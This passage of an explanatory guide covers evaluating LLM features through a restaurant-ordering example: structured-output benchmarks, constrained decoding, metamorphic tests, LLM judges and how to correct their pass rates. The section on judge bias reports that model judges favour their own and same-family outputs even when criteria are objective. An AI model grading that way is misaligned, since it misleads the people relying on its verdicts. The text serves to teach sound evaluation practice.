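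Even the guarantee of a valid format depends on the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on thousands of real schemas. The systems produced valid output for 86 to 96% of the simple schemas that describe function calls. For schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the best system succeeded on 41%, and OpenAI's succeeded on 9% because it rejected the rest in advance. Some systems also blocked valid outputs or let invalid ones through. Providers may support more of the JSON Schema language now, and the restaurant's schema is small, but its code should still validate each order on arrival.

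### Valid orders for the wrong food

The avocado sentence comes from OrderBench, a benchmark that Li (2026) built in *When JSON Is Not Enough* to measure the difference between a valid order and a correct one. It has 300 test cases, 30 in each of ten categories, based on a seven-item menu. Each case pairs a customer's sentence with the correct JSON object, which includes a status because the right response may be to accept the order, ask a question or refuse for safety reasons.

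Li ran every case in two modes on four open-weight models at temperature zero, for a total of 2,400 calls. In prompt-only mode, the prompt contained the schema and an instruction to return JSON. Schema mode used the same prompt, but the provider also enforced the schema.

An accepted order counted as a semantic success only if it had the right status, items, quantities, sizes, additions and removals, and recorded the customer's allergies and dietary needs. The sequence of the items didn't matter. Li also counted unsafe acceptances, where the model accepted an order that should not have gone to the kitchen, for instance because of an allergy or an item not on the menu.

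| Model | Mode | Schema validity | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| | Schema | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| | Schema | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| | Schema | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompt only | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
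| | Schema | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In schema mode, all four models had perfect schema validity, but their semantic success ranged from 2% to 81%. A test suite that checked only the schema would have scored all four the same.

Gemma's 41.7% is its rate across all ten categories, but five of them, such as simple orders and changes of size, produced no unsafe acceptances from any model. All 125 of Gemma's unsafe acceptances came from the other 150 cases, an error rate of 83%. In one of these cases, a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order.

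Qwen3 produced three orders that were valid under the schema but wrong. For the avocado sentence in schema mode, it ordered two bowls, both with avocado. It also accepted "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries" and added pineapple to a burger, although the menu didn't offer that extra.

Sentences that apply a change to only some of the items were hard for most of the models. GPT-OSS got 70% of them right in schema mode, Qwen3 7%, and the two smaller models none.

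Li recommends checking each valid order against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer for clarification if a check fails. A menu check would catch the pineapple, as would a stricter schema that listed the permitted extras. An ingredient check would catch the cheese sauce, but only if the model had recorded "no dairy" as a constraint. Neither check would catch the avocado, because another customer could reasonably order two vegan bowls with avocado. OrderBench detects that mistake because it stores the correct order. In the restaurant, only the customer knows the correct order, so the feature should read the order back before sending it to the kitchen.

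The success rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a real restaurant. Li wrote the cases from templates, used a single prompt and tested models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. The scoring is also strict, since leaving out a default size counts as a semantic failure even if the kitchen would make the right dish. GPT-OSS chose the correct status in 98.7% of cases in schema mode, so most of its failures were in the details of the order or in the recorded constraints, and some may have been harmless. Unsafe acceptances are harder to attribute to strict scoring, because each one is an order that should have been stopped.

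### Right fields, wrong values

Stronger models show a similar gap when they copy facts from documents into JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 text passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings. The models received the scanned documents and meetings as transcripts, so the test did not depend on their ability to read images or understand speech. Each record had a question, a schema and an answer key.

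OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came first overall, passed the schema check on 99.3% of records, but only 79.8% of its values matched the answer key, and 46.9% of its records matched completely. These averages give more weight to complex schemas and come mostly from the text passages. The 46.9% figure excludes the meetings, where no model got more than 0.9% of records entirely right.

One wrong value makes a whole record wrong, so a record with four values, each independently right 79.8% of the time, is right only about 41% of the time.

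Choosing a model by its schema validity can lead to a worse product. Nemotron 3 Nano passed the schema check 98.7% of the time and got 74.7% of values right, while GLM-4.7 passed 96.5% of the time and got 80.4% right. Some of the errors would be hard to spot without the source. In one record, the target market discussed in a meeting was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35".

Enforcing the schema did not solve this problem. When Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Schema validity rose for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, perhaps because the 2,048-token limit cut some outputs short.

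A larger comparison found similar results. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on extracting data from 995 emails written by GPT-4o. Adding schema enforcement to a prompt that already contained the schema and an example cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18, but the number of completely correct outputs fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. Wrong values and superfluous fields became more common, presumably in part because outputs that had been unreadable now contained values to compare.

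Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which has its own model in the ranking. That model came sixth, so the benchmark doesn't obviously favour it, but the company has a commercial interest in showing that structured extraction is difficult. The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could, and they estimate that about 3% of the text answers in their key are wrong. More seriously, their exact matching counts some right answers as errors.

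### Right content in the wrong form

In one example from the benchmark, the key gives the film director Hal Ashby's nationality as "American". A model that answers "United States" gets that value wrong, although any reader would understand it. The benchmark also rejects "First of December" where the key has "December 1st", and an ISBN without the letters "ISBN" in front. One of its schemas requires a free-text field called "reasoning". If the key contains a sentence there, very few good answers will match it word for word.

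The benchmark also compares lists position by position. If the restaurant used the benchmark's rules for text records, a correct avocado order with the plain bowl listed first would score zero for value accuracy. The rules require the output's fields to overlap with the key's by at least 95%, and swapping the bowls moves the avocado, which cuts the overlap to 80% or less. The order with avocado on both bowls would also score zero. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of strictness and point out that sequence matters in some records, such as a timeline.

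The rules a grader uses to read answers can change a score substantially. Kurt's *Say What You Mean* reanalysed recorded answers to a puzzle in which Llama 3 8B had to join the last letters of four names. A strict pattern that matched only "answer is" followed by four letters gave an accuracy of 35%. It rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E", with hyphens, and "AAA R", with a space. A more flexible pattern gave 61% on the same answers.

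In 2023 this kind of failure led many people to think GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave programming problems to the March and June versions of the model and told it to return only the code. They sent each output unchanged to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The share that LeetCode accepted fell from 52% to 10%. One reason was that the June version wrapped its programs in Markdown fences, which make a chat window display text as code but stop Python from running it.

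In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the study by Chen and colleagues contained no evidence of a loss of capability. They objected that it checked whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. That isn't quite fair, since the study's definition of success included passing LeetCode's tests. But a correct program inside code fences fails those tests too, so the fall to 10% doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Chen and colleagues themselves wrote that the code had become more correct.

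"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" describes the code fences GPT-4 began adding to its programs as a problem, because the prompt had asked for code only and the extra marks could break a larger system without anyone noticing. Someone choosing a model for its programming ability should remove the fences before testing, but a company whose software runs the output directly has a real failure, even if every program is correct.

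The restaurant's eval should therefore read each output with the same code as the live product. If that code removes Markdown fences, a fenced order is a success. If it doesn't, the order never reaches the kitchen, and the eval should count a failure. The grader should then interpret the order as the kitchen would, including filling in default sizes, before comparing it with the expected order. Free text, such as a confirmation message, needs a more flexible grader, perhaps an LLM judge. Tests of computer programs can also reject correct work over details nobody asked for.

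### Does enforcing a format harm the content?

Constrained decoding prevents format errors, but that is little help if it makes the content worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that format requirements lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter requirements generally lowered it more. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school maths problems in plain text but only 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. On classification tasks, however, JSON sometimes improved the results, probably because it narrowed the choice of answers.

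Researchers have since found several causes for the losses, and most of them have little to do with masking.

In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response to the last-letter puzzle. A model generates text in order, so reasoning that follows an answer can't improve that answer. Developers can avoid this by putting the reasoning field first.

The prompts were not equivalent. Kurt found that a JSON prompt in the study told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with an enforced format on all three reasoning tasks. Kurt works for .txt, which develops structured generation software, but *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) reproduced the result independently. When Castillo tested GPT-4o mini, however, enforcing a schema reduced accuracy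 on one task, tracking objects as people swap them, from 95% to 90%. With three worked examples in the prompt, it reduced accuracy from 93% to 66%.

**Asking for a format can itself reduce accuracy.** In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of the request separately from that of masking. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% on maths, science and logic problems when answering freely. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%, and also enforcing it through masking lowered it to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Three of the four commercial models showed almost no loss from the request alone, and some did better on logic puzzles. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also concludes that the same format can be harmless for a strong model and severely harmful for a weak one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that producing the format uses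 up a significant part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

Masking can also introduce errors, because it checks only the next token. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the schema forbids commas. The software blocks the comma, and the model may continue with "890000" instead of "89000". Lee and colleagues found that enforcing XML, another structured format, lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths by 59 points. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. JSON caused no such drop, perhaps because OpenAI had trained the model mainly on JSON.

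In most tests, however, masking is neutral or helpful. Geng and colleagues compared four constrained-decoding systems with unconstrained output on three reasoning tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B. None of the systems did worse than the unconstrained model on any task, and the best, Guidance, improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The Guidance project also hosts the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that enforcement matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and the required format stayed the same. The most consistent gains came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters in the name puzzle. The restaurant's list of permitted items is the same kind of rule.

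These gains seem to conflict with the small loss that Lee and colleagues measured. At least part of the difference comes from how the two groups scored broken outputs. When an output didn't parse, Lee and colleagues searched the text for the answer and gave credit if they found it. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't follow the format, so they credited masking with every output it made readable. Nguyen and colleagues' measure suits the restaurant better, because an order in broken JSON won't be filled even if its content is correct.

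OrderBench offers the most relevant comparison because Li used the same prompt with and without enforcement. With enforcement, semantic success fell by 1.7 points for GPT-OSS and 0.7 for Qwen3, the two largest models, but both differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.458 and 0.804). Enforcement made Llama's orders valid and reduced its unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

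These results don't prove that enforcement is harmless for ordering, because the 95% interval for GPT-OSS runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1.7. The interval is also calculated as if the 300 cases were independent, but many are rewordings of the same templates, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

If a format lowers accuracy, the developer can let the model work out the order in ordinary language and then ask it to convert the result to JSON. Lee and colleagues found that this two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. It used roughly twice as many tokens. Their tasks required more reasoning than a lunch order, so the benefit to the restaurant may be smaller. The restaurant can find out by running its test sentences through the same prompt with enforcement on and off, and comparing how many customers would have received the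 right food.

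## Grading outputs that have no single right answer

A grader can compare an order with a stored correct one, but this doesn't work for the message in which the feature reads the order back to the customer, because thousands of different messages would be fine. One example is "One vegan bowl with avocado and one without, $20.00 in total. Shall I send it to the kitchen?"

Developers have five main substitutes for an exact comparison. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, they are checks on single properties, similarity to a reference answer, tests of how the output changes with the input, an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader), and human review. The cheaper methods miss more errors, but they can remove obvious failures before anyone pays for a judge or a reviewer.

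### Properties that every good output has

Code can check some things about the message without knowing its wording:

```python
def check_message(message, order):
    assert len(message) <= 300                     # fits on a phone screen
    assert f"${order.total / 100:.2f}" in message  # states the right price
    assert message.endswith("?")                   # asks for confirmation
```

Property checks like these take almost no compute and need no answer key, so they work for any customer's sentence. Schema checks on the JSON order are also property checks. If every good message has the property, the check never fails a good message.

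But false passes are common. "Two vegan bowls, both with avocado, $20.00 in total. Shall I send it?" passes all three checks, although it describes the wrong food. A check can also easily reject a good message by requiring something that only most good messages have. The third check rejects "Is that right? If so, I'll send it to the kitchen" because the question comes first.

A short check can also hide a disagreement about what the property means. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes code or judge prompts to test them. They graded a model that extracted names from tweets, and all nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which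 only looked for the symbol, so it matched only one of these two people's grades.

The participants preferred code for checking formats, counts and required or forbidden phrases. Code works well for these checks, but checking whether a message describes the order correctly usually requires another method.

### Similarity to a reference answer

A developer can write one good message and measure how closely the model's message resembles it. The simplest measures count shared words. One common score is

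2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

which is 1 for identical sets of words and 0 for no overlap. If the reference is "Two vegan bowls, one with avocado and one without", which has nine words, two possible messages score as follows:

| Message | Words | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vegan bowls, both with avocado. (wrong) | 6 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Got it, we'll add avocado to just one of your bowls. (right) | 11 | 3 | 0.30 |

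The wrong message scores more than twice as high as the right one, so any pass mark that accepts the right message also accepts the wrong one.

Comparing embeddings reduces the dependence on exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|), which approaches 1 as they point in closer directions. "Without onions" and "hold the onions" can score high because they mean the same thing. But "contains nuts" and "contains no nuts" may also score high despite their opposite meanings, because they share a subject and most of their words.

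The developer also has to choose a pass mark, which Ma and colleagues call a key challenge. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) chose their cutoffs by examining trial results by hand, treating two texts as equivalent if they scored above 0.8 and as different if they scored below 0.4. Even so, 31% of the false alarms in their question-answering tests arose because the score failed to match different ways of saying the answer was unknown.

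Measuring similarity works best for short answers with few possible wordings. It can also show when a new model version writes very different messages from the old one, so someone knows to read them.

### Metamorphic relations

A developer who does not know the right output for a sentence may still know how the output should change when the sentence changes. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, turns this knowledge into an automatic check. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes the procedure. The tester takes an input *x*₁, applies a fixed change to get a second input *x*₂, runs the system *f* on both and compares the outputs. A metamorphic relation has the form

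*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

so whenever the inputs have the relationship *R*ᵢ, the outputs must have the relationship *R*ₒ. If they don't, the test reports a failure.

Suppose each entry in the restaurant's order also has a list of removals. Some useful relations are:

| Change to the customer's sentence | Required change in the order |
|---|---|
| Add "please" and "thank you" | None |
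| Add "no onions" to an order for one bowl | `removals` becomes `["onions"]` |
| Replace "two bowls" with "three bowls" | Only the quantity changes |
| Name the soup before the bowl instead of after it | None, apart from the sequence |

The onion relation takes a few lines of code:

```python
def check_no_onions(sentence):      # one bowl, onions not yet mentioned
    expected = take_order(sentence)
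    expected["removals"] = ["onions"]
    assert take_order(sentence + " No onions.") == expected
```

This test catches an order that still includes onions. It also catches one in which the model removed the onions but dropped the avocado too, which a check for the word "onions" would miss.

The developer writes each relation once and can then apply it to thousands of real, unlabelled sentences. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the product, running them after each change, and watching for a rise in the failure rate. Akimitsu in effect tested a relation of this kind, since the irrelevant passages should have left the answers to economics problems unchanged.

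An error that appears in both outputs goes unnoticed. If the feature puts avocado on both bowls whether or not the customer says "please", the politeness relation holds and the test passes. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, built 36 of them into a tool and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. They used datasets with answer keys, so they could compare the two kinds of check:

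| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Original output right** | 53% | 11% |
| **Original output wrong** | 27% | 10% |

The relations therefore flagged only a little over a quarter of the wrong original outputs. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed even though the original output was right, probably in most cases because the changed input produced an error. An answer key for the original inputs would not have revealed those errors.

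The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. False alarms most often came from changes that altered the input too much or too little. For example, a simulated typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul", which could confuse a human reader too. The 62% figure weights every combination of relation, task and model equally, so a developer who picks the better relations can get a higher share of real faults.

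The restaurant should get fewer false alarms because code can compare two orders exactly. Cho and colleagues had no problems comparing outputs in a task with only three possible labels, but many with free-form answers. They also used older models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Random variation causes another kind of false alarm. If the feature gets a sentence right in 90% of runs, two independent runs are both right only 81% of the time. The politeness test could then fail in up to 19% of pairs even if politeness had no effect. When Cho and colleagues repeated their failed tests, only 28% failed in all ten runs. Also running the unchanged sentence twice, over many trials, shows how often the two orders differ by chance. Only failures beyond that rate are evidence that politeness matters.

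### Building and measuring an LLM judge

No metamorphic relation can establish that a message is clear or friendly. For such criteria, developers often write a prompt that asks a language model to grade the output. The restaurant's judge might receive the order, the message and these instructions:

```text
For each question, give a one-sentence reason, then answer yes or no.
1. Does the message describe exactly the items and extras in the order?
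2. Does it include every allergy recorded in the order?
3. Would a customer understand it on first reading?
```

A list of criteria like this is called a rubric. Separate yes-or-no questions make it easier to see why a message failed than a single mark out of ten does. If a criterion involves facts about ingredients, the judge also needs the recipe sheet, as in claim-by-claim checking.

The developer should enforce a format for the verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), software failed to read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts when the model gave them in free text.

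A judge is another language-model feature, so it needs an eval of its own:

1. Collect messages that the feature has really written, including enough bad ones.
2. Have a person grade each message without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Use some of the graded messages to improve the judge's prompt.
4. Run the finished judge on the rest and compare its verdicts with the person's.

Suppose the last step uses 100 good and 100 bad messages, and the judge accepts 98 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones. Its sensitivity (the share of good messages it accepts) is 98%, and its specificity (the share of bad messages it rejects) is 50%.

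A single agreement figure would hide this weakness. If 95% of the restaurant's messages are good, this judge agrees with the person about 95.6% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50). A judge that accepted every message would agree 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

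The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of zero, and the restaurant's judge gets about 0.51. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models for *Reliability without Validity*, the largest test of this kind. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large, because the 85% figure also left out cases that people had called a tie.

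A judge's score on a public benchmark is also a poor guide to its quality on another task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. So the restaurant has to measure its judge on the restaurant's own messages.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once the developer knows the judge's two error rates, simple algebra can correct the pass rate it reports. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The judge accepts a share *s* of the good outputs and a share 1 − *c* of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

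*p* = *s*θ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ) = (*s* + *c* − 1)θ + (1 − *c*)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges.

Suppose the restaurant's judge accepts 85% of 1,000 new messages. The corrected rate is

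(0.85 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.48 ≈ 73%

Working forwards confirms the result. If 729 of the messages are good and 271 are bad, the judge accepts about 715 of the good ones and 135 of the bad ones, for a total of 850. The restaurant would have believed that 15% of its messages were bad when the true figure was 27%.

The formula also shows that this judge understates every improvement. The observed rate changes by only *s* + *c* − 1 = 0.48 points for each one-point change in the true rate, so a new prompt that raises the true rate by 10 points appears to raise it by only 4.8.

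A lenient judge can also understate quality. Lee and colleagues show that the error changes direction when the true rate is (1 − *c*) / (2 − *s* − *c*), which is about 96% for the restaurant's judge. Above that rate, the good messages the judge rejects outnumber the bad ones it accepts.

A low reported defect rate is almost meaningless if the judge misses most defects, and a judge that reports none could be unable to detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges of agents that carry out transactions for customers and found that the judges detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If a judge rejects a fifth of bad outputs and no good ones, a reported defect rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. The paper treats this calculation as an illustration, because it measured detection by kind of defect and not by individual output.

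The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one, because the developer has only estimated *s* and *c*. With *n* judged outputs, *m*₁ good examples and *m*₀ bad examples, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

The first term is the sampling error of the observed rate. The second and third come from the uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity, and the division magnifies all three. For the restaurant, with 1,000 judged messages and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 65% to 81%, whereas the uncorrected interval would be 83% to 87% and would miss the true rate. Even an unlimited number of judged messages would leave an error of about 7 points either way.

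*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when *s* + *c* − 1 is small. When this value is zero, the judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so its pass rate gives no information about their quality.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both sources of uncertainty by simulation. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs from different reviewers as similar or not. On a sample of 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. The researchers resampled the papers and drew new values of both rates 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

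A weak judge may not be worth using. If a person graded 200 randomly chosen messages and the restaurant ignored the judge, the standard error would be 3.1 points, lower than the 4.2 points above. A judge with a specificity of 95% would reduce the error to about 2.0 points and would be worth using. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges improved on human grading alone in this sense on votes from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

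The developer can reuse the labelled examples for later versions of the feature, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. A new prompt could reduce the obvious errors, which the judge usually catches, and leave mostly subtle ones. The judge's specificity would then fall and the old correction would be too small, so the developer should label some new outputs after a major change.

### Length, style and a model's own outputs

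A judge's error rates also change if its verdicts depend on features unrelated to quality. Researchers test for such biases by changing the style of an answer but not its content and checking whether the verdict changes, which is in effect a metamorphic test of the judge.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In others, one answer used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one:

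| Judge | Bias towards length | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare the answers in 30 of the formatted pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

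Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both strongly preferred longer answers in Soumik's test. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which vary in quality as well as length. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, although there were only 50 of them.

The newest judges are less affected by the order of the answers they compare, a well-known problem with earlier judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. To exclude random variation, they subtracted the verdicts that changed when they repeated the same prompt. The models hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places.

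The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges but were more biased. The same prompts misled both kinds of judge. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

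Judges also favour their own outputs, even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that code could verify. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if the output was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

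Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a model judge from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and concealing the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, but reasoning models still showed it.

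The restaurant should therefore choose a judge from a different developer than the model that writes its messages. This matters most when the restaurant is comparing two models and one is from the same family as the judge. To test for the other biases, it can add bullet points or a friendly sentence to messages that a person has already graded, then run the judge again. If customers never see the formatting, code can remove it before the message goes to the judge.

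### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge's verdict can vary for the same reasons as any other model output, even at temperature zero. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical answers, at temperature zero with the model version fixed. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once.

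Most of the inconsistency in a model judge's verdicts comes from close comparisons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of similarly good answers and asked two older OpenAI models to compare each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. It took 11 votes for the majority to match that of all 50 with 95% probability.

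Such changes matter less for an overall pass rate, because they partly cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top of Ayyagari's rankings in all ten runs. The correction formula also allows for these changes, provided the developer takes the same number of votes per output when measuring sensitivity and specificity as in the eval. They matter more if a developer relies on a single verdict to decide whether a particular bug is fixed.

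Repeating an LLM judge's grading doesn't remove the judge's biases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges of school essays gave consistent scores when repeated but were too harsh or too lenient, each in its own way. In the paper's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position.

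Using several different judges is a better idea, but they often make the same mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for correlated errors, which puts the majority's accuracy at only 82% when the correlation is 0.5. In the paper's own experiment, panels of judges brought little benefit for this reason.

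### Human review and shifting criteria

Human review is the most expensive method, and every other method partly depends on it, since a person has to write the reference answers and label the examples for the judge. Its great advantage is that people can notice problems that no rubric mentions. They are less good at counting words and often accept fluent errors when in a hurry. They also disagree with one another. *LLM Judges as Raters* used the typical difference between two trained raters as its standard for accuracy, and the best LLM judge met it on only one of four sets of essays.

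The restaurant can have two people grade the same small sample independently and then discuss the messages they disagree on, because a disagreement often means that the criterion is unclear. Reviewers should also look at messages that the judge accepted, because checking only rejections can't reveal a low specificity. When the practitioners in the EvalGen study checked their automatic graders on new outputs, all but one looked mainly for good outputs that a grader had wrongly rejected.

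People also change their criteria as they read outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began with the rule that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of it was. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

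People cannot foresee every way an output might go wrong. The restaurant's developer might start by requiring the message to list every ingredient, then read thirty messages and find them tiresome. The developer might also find "Your food is on its way!" in a message that should ask for confirmation, an error no one would have thought to forbid in advance.

The study was small, and its participants worked only briefly on one unfamiliar task, so their criteria might have settled later. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see what mistakes students make.

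This makes it harder to write the tests first, as many programmers like to do. A programmer can write the test for `order_total` before the function exists, because the right total depends only on the menu prices. For the message, the developer can write some checks in advance, such as whether it gives the right price and mentions every allergy. Criteria for clarity and tone should stay provisional until somebody has read real outputs. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first.

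After each change of criterion, the developer has to regrade the earlier examples, measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again, and rerun the old version of the feature before comparing it with the new one. Otherwise, a rise in the pass rate may only mean that the standard has become easier.

The change from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" may have corrected a rule that was stricter than anyone needed, or it may have let a model pass despite repeated mistakes. To tell which, the developer can ask whether customers would accept the looser rule, and write down the reason for the change before looking at the new pass rate. If the messages often leave out a customer's nut allergy, the developer should keep the stricter rule and fix the feature.

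## Passing the tests versus doing the intended job

Code seems to avoid most of these grading problems. A programmer can fix a bug in many ways, but a unit test can run any of the fixes and check the result, so nobody has to compare wordings or rely on an LLM judge. Code generation has therefore become the best-measured language-model feature. Researchers have also checked the tests by having experienced programmers review the models' code, and have found both false passes and false fails.

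### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. Somebody has already resolved the issue with a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), which the project's maintainers have merged into the main code. The pull request also contains unit tests.

As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. It edits the code, and the benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the resulting patch:

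- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

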